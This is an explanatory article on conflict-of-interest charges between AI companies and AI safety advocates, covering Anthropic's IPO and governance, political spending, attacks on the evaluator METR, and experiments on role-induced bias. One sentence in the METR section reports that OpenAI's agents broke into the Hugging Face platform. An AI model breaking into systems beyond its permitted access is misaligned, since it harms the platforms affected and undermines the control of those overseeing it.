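# Conflict-of-interest charges between AI builders and AI safety advocates

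## What is a conflict of interest, and what does each side have at stake?

Someone has a conflict of interest when other people rely on their judgement and they have a stake of their own, such as money or status, that could distort it. Lawyers and accountants have long had rules about such conflicts, and doctors and universities began to worry about them in the 1980s. Accusations of conflict of interest are now common in the argument over how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is. Builders, meaning the people who run, work for or invest in the companies developing the most capable AI models, stand to make a great deal of money if development continues. Their critics say this makes them poor judges of its dangers. Many of these critics are safety advocates: researchers, campaigners and funders outside the companies who work to reduce severe risks from AI, such as a system that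 escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. Builders and some officials reply that the advocates have stakes too, including their careers, their ties to donors and their need to raise money.

### What the term means

In the best-known definition, which comes from medicine, a conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will influence a person's judgement about a primary interest more than it should. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine set out this definition in 2009 in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, drawing on a 1993 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The primary interest is whatever the judgement ought to serve, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or the integrity of the research for a researcher. A secondary interest is something else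 the person might get out of the decision, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. There is usually nothing wrong with wanting these things.

The philosopher Michael Davis emphasizes that someone else relies on the conflicted person's judgement. *Conflict of Interest*, a study of the problem in law and governance, quotes Davis's definition, in which the interest has "a tendency to interfere with the proper exercise of his judgement" on somebody else's behalf. On this account, an investor who campaigns openly against an AI safety law has an interest but no conflict, because nobody has asked that investor for a neutral opinion. The same investor would have a conflict on a government panel that decides whether a model is safe to release. Most people in the AI dispute stand somewhere between those two positions, because they argue for a cause and also offer themselves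 to the public as experts on a question the public cannot check. The primary interest in their case is an accurate account of how dangerous the technology is.

Saying that someone has a conflict of interest implies little about the person, as a school basketball game shows. Referees have long had an unwritten rule against working at a school their own child attends. One American officials' association with 300 members put the rule in a written policy in 2015, and according to Referee's *Recognize and Reject Conflicts of Interest*, no single incident had prompted the change. Suppose a parent referees a game at their child's school anyway and, in the last minute, calls a foul on the visiting team. The parent had a conflict of interest before the game began, whatever happened afterwards. But the visiting player may really have committed the foul. The parent may also have leaned towards the visitors.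 Davis's *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* makes this point about an engineer on a committee that judges grant proposals competing with the engineer's own. The engineer may favour their own proposal, or may "bend over backward to be fair" and go too easy on the rivals, and cannot know which. And a parent who does favour the home team may sincerely have seen a foul where a stranger would have seen clean play.

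So a spectator who knows that the referee's daughter is on the team can't conclude that there was no foul, but can fairly say that the call is weaker evidence of one than a stranger's call would be.

People accused of a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their decisions or reputation, not their finances. The National Academies committee had two replies. First, outsiders can rarely establish another person's motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Second, most of the people affected can't judge the decision itself, and those who can may not be able to do so until the damage is done. The committee therefore treated a conflict of interest as a fact about a person's situation, not a finding about their character. The second reply applies rather well to AI, since much of the argument is about systems that nobody has built yet.

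### Whether careers and beliefs count

Rules on conflicts of interest deal mostly with money, because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship. The committee did not think money was more corrupting than the others. Scholars disagree about whether interests other than money count as conflicts. The answer matters here because much of the charge against safety advocates concerns their careers, beliefs and reputations.

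Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that most nonfinancial interests are not conflicts of interest. Every researcher has a training, a school of thought and hopes of promotion, and if all of these are conflicts, then nobody is free of them and the term stops being useful. They offer some rules of thumb for telling the difference. A scientist can, at least in theory, get rid of a conflict of interest, for example by selling shares, but cannot undo a scientific education. A conflict pushes judgement in a predictable direction, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. A conflict's influence can also spread well beyond one person, as when a company sponsors a whole field of research.

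Lab equity, meaning shares in a company that develops the most capable ("frontier") AI models, passes all of these tests. A long-held conviction that AI is dangerous fails the first, since its holder cannot set it aside at will. A salary from an organisation that exists to reduce AI risk is harder to classify. It is money, the person could resign, and it plausibly biases them in one direction. Bero and Grundy's distinction therefore does not neatly separate builders from advocates.

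Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) take the opposing view in *Understanding “interests”*. They argue that status, belief and personal ties strongly influence behaviour, and cite writers who think reputation may influence it more than money does. They add that financial and non-financial interests are often too intertwined to treat separately.

There is some reason to be wary of how people use the broader notion of conflict of interest, which includes non-financial interests, meaning stakes in reputation, career, belief or belonging. Bero and Grundy describe a 2005 Scottish case in which the judge considered Imperial Tobacco's highly paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid experts, who had devoted their careers to their research. They also cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration. Each time an expert stood aside over an "intellectual" conflict,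 the committee's decision favoured industry, and no expert had to stand aside for supporting a drug. A company with money at stake can evidently benefit from complaints about its critics' convictions. But convictions and careers may still bias judgement, and the broader notion is more practical here because both sides of the AI dispute have financial and non-financial stakes.

### How interests shape what a group believes

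An interest can bias a person's judgment through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence more favourably because it supports a conclusion one wants. Someone doing this looks harder and longer for flaws in an unwelcome study than in a welcome one. People generally can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable to them. The effect can therefore be strongest where the evidence is thin or ambiguous, as it is for forecasts about future AI.

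In *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (2004), Moore and Loewenstein argue that self-interest works automatically and often unconsciously, while a sense of duty to others usually takes some deliberate thought. If they are right, a person can feel scrupulous and still be biased. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) gives the example of an auditor who badly wants to keep a client and then struggles to review the client's accounts impartially. Asking such an auditor whether the fee affected the audit would be of little use, even if the auditor answered honestly.

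The other route is a selection effect, a skew in a group's views that comes from who joins and who stays. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 think a catastrophe is likely. Half of those 100 take jobs at safety organisations, and so do 2% of the other 900. The safety organisations now employ 68 of the researchers, and 50 of them (74%) expect a catastrophe, compared with about 5% of the 932 who went elsewhere. Nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly, yet someone who visited only the safety organisations would greatly overestimate how many AI researchers expect a catastrophe, and someone who visited only the companies would underestimate it.

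Real departures work the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began when its seven founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes both departures. After each one, the remaining staff were probably a little less worried on average than the staff had been before.

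Selection doesn't show that a group is mistaken. People may have joined safety organisations because they studied the evidence and found it alarming, in which case the worried group is also better informed. Selection does undermine the argument from headcount, since agreement adds little when people joined a group because they already agreed. Removing the financial stake, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, also leaves selection in place. If a company's staff sold all their shares, the company would still employ only people willing to work there.

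### Who the parties are

Dividing the debate into two sides is a simplification. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, and the organisations involved are just as mixed.

The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their investors hold equity, a share of ownership that rises or falls in value with the company. Anthropic's investors, as Fortune (2026) listed them before the company sold shares to the public, include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, several venture capital firms, and sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Some of them also have other reasons to care how Anthropic does, since Google builds rival models and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train models.

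Evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), are outside organisations that test AI models or review companies' safety claims. They need access that only the companies can grant, so they have some stake in staying on good terms with those companies. Research nonprofits study how to keep AI systems under control or how governments might regulate them, while campaign groups press for particular laws. Foundations and individual donors fund much of this work. Many of the early funders came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar.

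Anthropic belongs in several of these groups. It builds frontier models, and ABC News has called it "one of the loudest voices raising warnings" about them. It has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026), and its founders and many of its staff have promised shares to charity. On 19 November 2026 it became the first major AI lab to sell shares to the public and list them on a stock exchange, through an initial public offering (IPO). It ended that day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

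Even deciding which interest is primary is difficult here. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, commits it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Making money for stockholders is therefore part of an Anthropic director's job. Wiersma and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine, a fertility company whose code of conduct told doctors that their primary responsibility was to the company and its shareholders. The ethicist Christopher Mayes, whose example it is, argues that once nobody can say which interest comes first, the idea of a conflict of interest no longer applies. Others reply that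 two obligations can conflict without either outranking the other. The reply seems right for AI, at least when a company's leaders tell the public how safe a model is, because the public wants to know about the model and the directors' duty to stockholders does not make the leaders' answer more reliable.

Anthropic has tried to address this through its corporate structure. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders, through a company they own, hold a separate class of shares that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to stockholders. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

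### What each side has at stake

For builders the largest stake is usually equity. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares. Each holding is worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and changes by about $240 million with every $1 change in the share price. Many employees will become millionaires as they sell their stock, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports, but most can't sell much of it yet. Canelakes gives the lockup, the period after a listing during which insiders must hold their shares, as up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, so even employees who wanted to end the conflict by selling would have to wait. Builders also have a stake in their market position. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic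 tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up AI development, which is also one of the things safety advocates fear most. A builder who concluded that this was too dangerous to attempt would be giving up the business plan. Builders have non-financial interests too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they believed a company could develop this technology responsibly, and they have spent more than five years acting on that belief and staked their reputations on it.

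Safety advocates depend mainly on grants and donations. An advocate who became convinced that the risk was small might have to find other work, and would probably lose some friends and professional standing. Such pressures aren't unique to AI. The *RCR Casebook*, from the US government's Office of Research Integrity (ORI), describes non-financial conflicts as common throughout academic research, where people seek recognition and advancement. Advocates also have political influence at stake, since those whom politicians believe about the danger get a say in the laws. And some have a stake in the companies' success through lab-linked funding, meaning donations whose size depends on the value of lab equity. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, though Canelakes notes that the pledges are revocable and the recipients undecided. Pollard found nonprofits in fields from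 global health to animal welfare already hoping for some of the new wealth. Some of it may take years to reach them, because donors can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends grants over time. These accounts have no minimum annual payout. A safety group that hopes for such a grant has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high, even while its staff build their careers on warning about what Anthropic makes.

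## What has each side accused the other of?

### The charge against builders

The charge against AI builders is that they have a conflict of interest, even if none of them is dishonest. The people who decide whether to release a frontier model will usually be much poorer if they decide against it. They also know more than anyone else about what the model can do, and they choose how much of that to publish. Some spend heavily to elect politicians who favour the rules they want. If they misjudge the danger, most of the people who suffer will have had no say in the decision.

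Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) focuses on political spending. By its count, AI companies and a handful of executives and investors gave more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, and "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors. The total includes money from both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's, though the two want quite different laws. The complaint applies to both because it is about how much influence a few people have over rules in which they have a stake.

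### Four charges against advocates

Critics of safety advocates tend to run several accusations together. At least four of them are distinct:

- Advocates get paid to be alarmed. Their salaries and grants depend on the risk being real, so they overstate it.
- Advocates serve the biggest companies, which want regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it should restrain. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford to comply with strict safety rules, and a start-up could not.
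- Warnings are hype. A technology that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth investing in, so alarm raises AI companies' valuations.
- Advocates go easy on Anthropic, because their donors own its shares.

The charges of hype and of leniency contradict each other most directly. Suppose METR, the nonprofit evaluator, finds that a new Claude model is good at breaking into computer networks. An evaluator with a stake in Anthropic has a reason to publish the finding and make it vivid if frightening findings raise Anthropic's value, and a reason to play it down if they lower it. A critic can sensibly reply that talk about the power of AI in general helps Anthropic while evidence of a particular fault in Claude hurts it, but the critic has to draw that distinction before reading the report. Otherwise an alarming report counts as hype and a mild one as leniency, and nothing METR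 wrote could count in its favour. Bero and Grundy's test for a conflict of interest was that it pushes judgement in a predictable direction, and a critic who makes both charges at once has not predicted a direction.

The charge that safety groups are paid to be alarmed also conflicts with the charge that they go easy on Anthropic, but less sharply. A group could exaggerate the danger of AI as a whole and still keep quiet about one company. Someone could check whether a group does this by comparing what it writes about Anthropic with what it writes about OpenAI or Meta in similar cases.

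The capture and hype charges are compatible, since in both the large companies gain from talk of danger. They are harder to reconcile with another common complaint, that advocates will ruin the American industry. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, telling the *New York Post* that the main consequence of "AI doomerism" would be that America falls behind in the global AI race. Strict rules could in principle protect the leading companies at home while slowing the whole country down, but it is far from obvious that a company expecting both would find the protection worth the delay.

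### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Most of these charges were in circulation by June 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen (2023) borrows an economists' story about Prohibition in the United States in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers profited from it because it closed their legal competitors. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, since the banks that were then "too big to fail" are now much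 larger.

Andreessen allows that the Baptists may be sincere and even right, but he still expects the bootleggers to use them as cover. So the capture charge, at least as he makes it, is an objection to a policy. Even if it is correct about who would profit from a licensing law, it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

Andreessen aims his charge about pay at the advocates themselves. He writes that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. He says that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. The writer Alan Jacobs objected, in marginal notes on the essay, that one of Andreessen's supporting links led to a report by Stanford researchers who already had jobs at the university and who had found many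 benefits in AI along with some causes for concern. His objection points to a distinction that Andreessen misses. A Stanford professor keeps the same salary whatever the report concludes, but an employee of an organisation that exists to reduce AI risk may not.

The essay also contains an early form of the hype charge. When the physicist Robert Oppenheimer agonised over having built the atomic bomb, the mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have remarked that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen thinks this explains why some people who build and fund AI also warn about it, and he advises readers to watch what they do rather than what they say. His version of the charge is about vanity, while later critics made it about share prices.

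Andreessen says that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and he argues against the risk directly. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so the idea that it might decide to kill anyone is a category error. He also says that those who believe in the danger can't say what evidence would prove them wrong. He then uses motives to explain why people hold a view he has already rejected, so that explanation depends on his argument about the technology being right.

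### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 the capture charge came from people who wanted more rules for AI companies. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. The three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, and one of his aides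 was a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had close ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that licensing would entrench a few companies, and that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

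Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not send fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. That addresses the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but not the possibility that his grantees would have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

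Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, responded to the capture charge by arguing that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and so help smaller firms, which weren't building anything dangerous enough to need them. Other experts disputed this. The effect on start-ups depends largely on whether a law applies only above a certain size or requires every developer to hold a licence. The companies' own positions fit the charge only in part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it that June because it looked like "picking winners". Anthropic was the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, so his opposition weakens the charge.

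Stretton's complaint is about who pays the people who help write laws. It would hold even if every fellow gave excellent advice, so most of this does not refute it.

### Subpoenas to nonprofits

Two years later, the accusers included a senior official and a frontier company. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Responding to an essay by Clark about his fears of AI, Sacks claimed that Anthropic was spreading fear to win laws that would help it and burden start-ups with paperwork. Anthropic had been the only major lab to endorse SB 53, a Californian law that requires large AI companies to report on safety.

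SB 53 is a poor example of what Sacks described, because its reporting duties fall on large companies. Zeff adds that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not have made an enemy of the federal government. OpenAI should have gained as much from regulatory capture as Anthropic, but it had lobbied against the law and preferred uniform federal rules. It is still possible to make the narrower charge that Anthropic expects to cope with safety rules better than its rivals do.

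In the same week, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the company's subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) to nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, had sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure. Kwon said OpenAI found it suspicious that several organisations then opposed the plan too, and that this raised questions about "who was funding them" and whether they were coordinating. One of them, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and six other groups for communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

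It is fair to ask who pays an advocate, and critics ask the same question about builders. But suspicion of Musk does not obviously explain why OpenAI also demanded Encode's communications about its support for SB 53. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and had not received a subpoena, said OpenAI wanted to silence critics and deter other nonprofits. He pointed out that much of the safety community is also critical of Musk's company. Many other nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his career at risk.

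### The attacks on METR

The charge of leniency became prominent in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew a great deal of attention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay proposing that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have.

On 14 September Bass (2026) posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked for a congressional investigation. He argues that METR depends on Anthropic's survival because Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds Anthropic shares and funds organisations that in turn fund METR. The same money, he says, supports journalism about AI risk, which creates demand for evaluators, and the fear also advertises Anthropic's models and prepares the way for regulatory capture. Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Curi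 (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, so Bass's argument could at most show that METR depends on Anthropic indirectly, through donors. Bass also argues that the alarm gets louder as Anthropic grows, whatever the facts, though he concedes that AI might be getting scarier too. We would expect alarm to rise in either case, so its rise can't show which explanation is right.

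A more careful version of the charge doesn't rely on money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that by this standard METR would probably have to stand aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no powers that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, makes the same comparison more bluntly, with the phrase "grading its own homework".

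Curi found ties to OpenAI as well. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to testing models. This reasonably explains how the ties came about, but it does not make them harmless.

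Other critics objected to METR's politics. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens AI safety to what it calls the "censorship industry" around social media, and complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that effective altruists set up Humans First, a group that recruits conservatives to the cause of AI safety, and disguised it as a grassroots movement. If true, this would be a good reason to distrust the group's account of itself, but little evidence of a financial stake in any company.

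The attacks on METR also imply opposite remedies. Gyges thinks METR is too weak and too friendly to restrain Anthropic, and would presumably want a stronger overseer. Foundation for Freedom Online fears that evaluators are becoming overseers. Curi reports that White House officials favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself, which would remove the problem of a conflicted evaluator by leaving the judgement to the companies.

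### Model Republic's study of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each spiked just after Coxon resigned.

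Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government. Johnston names Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the *All-In* podcast and three political groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

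The study is better evidence that accusers had interests of their own than that they coordinated. Anyone can check that a venture capital firm or a super PAC has a stake in AI policy. The spike is harder to interpret because Coxon's posts had drawn 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, and people who disagreed with them would have replied at about the same time with or without a plan. A keyword search also misses people who make the same criticism in other words, so it can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Applying the same method to posts supporting Coxon would probably turn up connected organisations as well.

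Johnston has a stake in the dispute too. His study defends safety groups against their critics, and he works for one, the Midas Project, which campaigns on AI and which the newsletter Obsolete describes as an industry watchdog. That is no reason to throw out his data, but another researcher, ideally one with no side, should repeat the search and the sorting before anyone relies on the proportions. Even if the industry did organise the whole backlash, that would not change who METR's staff are friends with.

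### What the accusers have at stake

Sacks founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Venture firms profit when start-ups grow quickly, and many start-ups now build or depend on AI. He now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and he still warns of regulatory capture when AI companies ask the government to coordinate a slowdown. By Davis's definition, his interest as an investor is a conflict because he holds that advisory role. How serious the conflict is depends on what he and his firm own.

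In *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action are senior executives at Craft. The group campaigns against AI regulation and repeats Sacks's warnings about capture. Craft replied that it is neither a donor to the group nor involved in it, and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

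Andreessen's stake is more straightforward, because his firm invests in technology companies, many of them start-ups of the kind he says regulation would crush. If readers should discount the views of people who are "paid to be doomers", they should equally discount those of an investor who says that AI will save the world. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, was a White House adviser on AI when he joined Sacks and Kwon in criticising safety advocates in October 2025. Andreessen has also given $25 million to Leading the Future, the sister organisation of Leamer's group, Build American AI.

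### Political spending on both sides

Leading the Future is the largest of the political networks. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, and it started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman has since pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and that an aide to another large donor, Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving at all.

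Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election records that Amodei has given it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the associated nonprofit, Public First Action, in two equal gifts, and says that neither can be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The restriction matters less than it seems, because funding a group's policy work frees it to spend other donors' money on politics. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have also given to safety PACs.

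By 6 November the safety side had spent more on the elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from safety groups and their populist allies. Another tracker, cited by Stan, gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both totals may change, because the super PACs' reports on the end of the campaign were not due until 3 December. The totals cover only election spending, so they exclude Anthropic's $40 million. They include almost nothing from Innovation Council Action, which had promised to spend $100 million but set up a PAC that closed without raising or spending any money.

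The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The *New York Post* gave a much larger figure. Citing a report from the Bull Moose Project, it wrote that a network of "doomer" donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *Post*'s article deceptive and says that about $611 million went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations, roughly a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

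Neither side is open about all of its donors. Public First Action campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, but it has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it does not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future has moved more than $30 million through newly created corporations in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

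## How much do money and other interests bend judgement?

A list of who pays whom can show that someone has a conflict of interest, but not how much it has affected their judgement. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure that effect in two ways. Some assign people to a side at random and test whether their opinions shift to favour it. Others compare the results of studies on the same subject that had different funders. Almost all of this work concerns lawsuits, accounting, medicine and food, so applying it to AI takes some care.

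### People who got their side by chance

If staff at AI companies worry less about catastrophe than staff at safety groups do, the whole difference could come from the views they held before they were hired. An experimenter can rule that out by randomly assigning people to employers.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied this in the 1990s with a simulated lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the version they published with colleagues in 1995. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants, one playing each party, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows that the other has the same pages. A judge has also read them and decided what the driver should pay. The pair have half an hour to settle, and each loses $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an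 agreement. If they fail, the judge's figure applies. These sums are imaginary, but participants gain or lose a real dollar for every $10,000. Before bargaining, both guess the judge's figure, and each earns a dollar for a guess within $5,000 of it.

The judge had awarded $30,560. In an earlier version, from 1993, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', although participants knew that the other side would not see their guesses, according to McAdams's (1998) review. The 1995 version varied when people learned their side. Of the pairs who learned it before reading the testimony, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who learned it afterwards, whose guesses no longer differed by side. Apparently people became biased while reading, and those who had already formed an opinion did not revise it to suit their new role. If the same is true of AI, someone who studied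 the risks before joining OpenAI or a safety group is a more reliable source on them than someone who learned about them on the job.

However, the gap between the 72% and 94% settlement rates is not reliable. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and their statistical analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, partly because the participants who weighed the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the drop in settlements. That seems generous, although this bias may well make people less likely to settle.

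Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) later tested a remedy in *Creating Convergence*. They gave the same lawsuit to 98 MBA students, rewarded accurate guesses of the award with money or points towards a course grade, and had half of the students first write down the weaknesses in their own case. Among the other half, plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 higher than defendants on average, a gap equal to about 70% of the actual award, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who wrote down weaknesses, the gap was $4,676 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because they also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the reverse. But a warning about bias was not enough by itself in earlier research by Babcock and Loewenstein, where people who learned about the bias expected to see it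 in their opponent and thought themselves immune.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that law students, despite being trained to argue either side of a question, tended to predict victory for the side they had just argued. In groups of three, 391 students at two leading American law schools acted out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one for the defendant and one playing the judge. They then predicted, anonymously, who would win the real case. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The students who had played judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. In two of the semesters, half the students saw a reminder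 to answer as neutral observers, and it made no detectable difference.

### Auditors, and payment for accuracy

Working professionals show a similar bias, though the evidence is thinner. One experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. They read about five companies whose accounts raised questions that the accounting rules did not settle. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 27 tries if the role made no difference. The auditors' own views of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

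Eight percentage points is a notable effect for such a mild set-up, in which the clients were imaginary and nobody had to defend a decision. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a court convicted it of obstructing justice.

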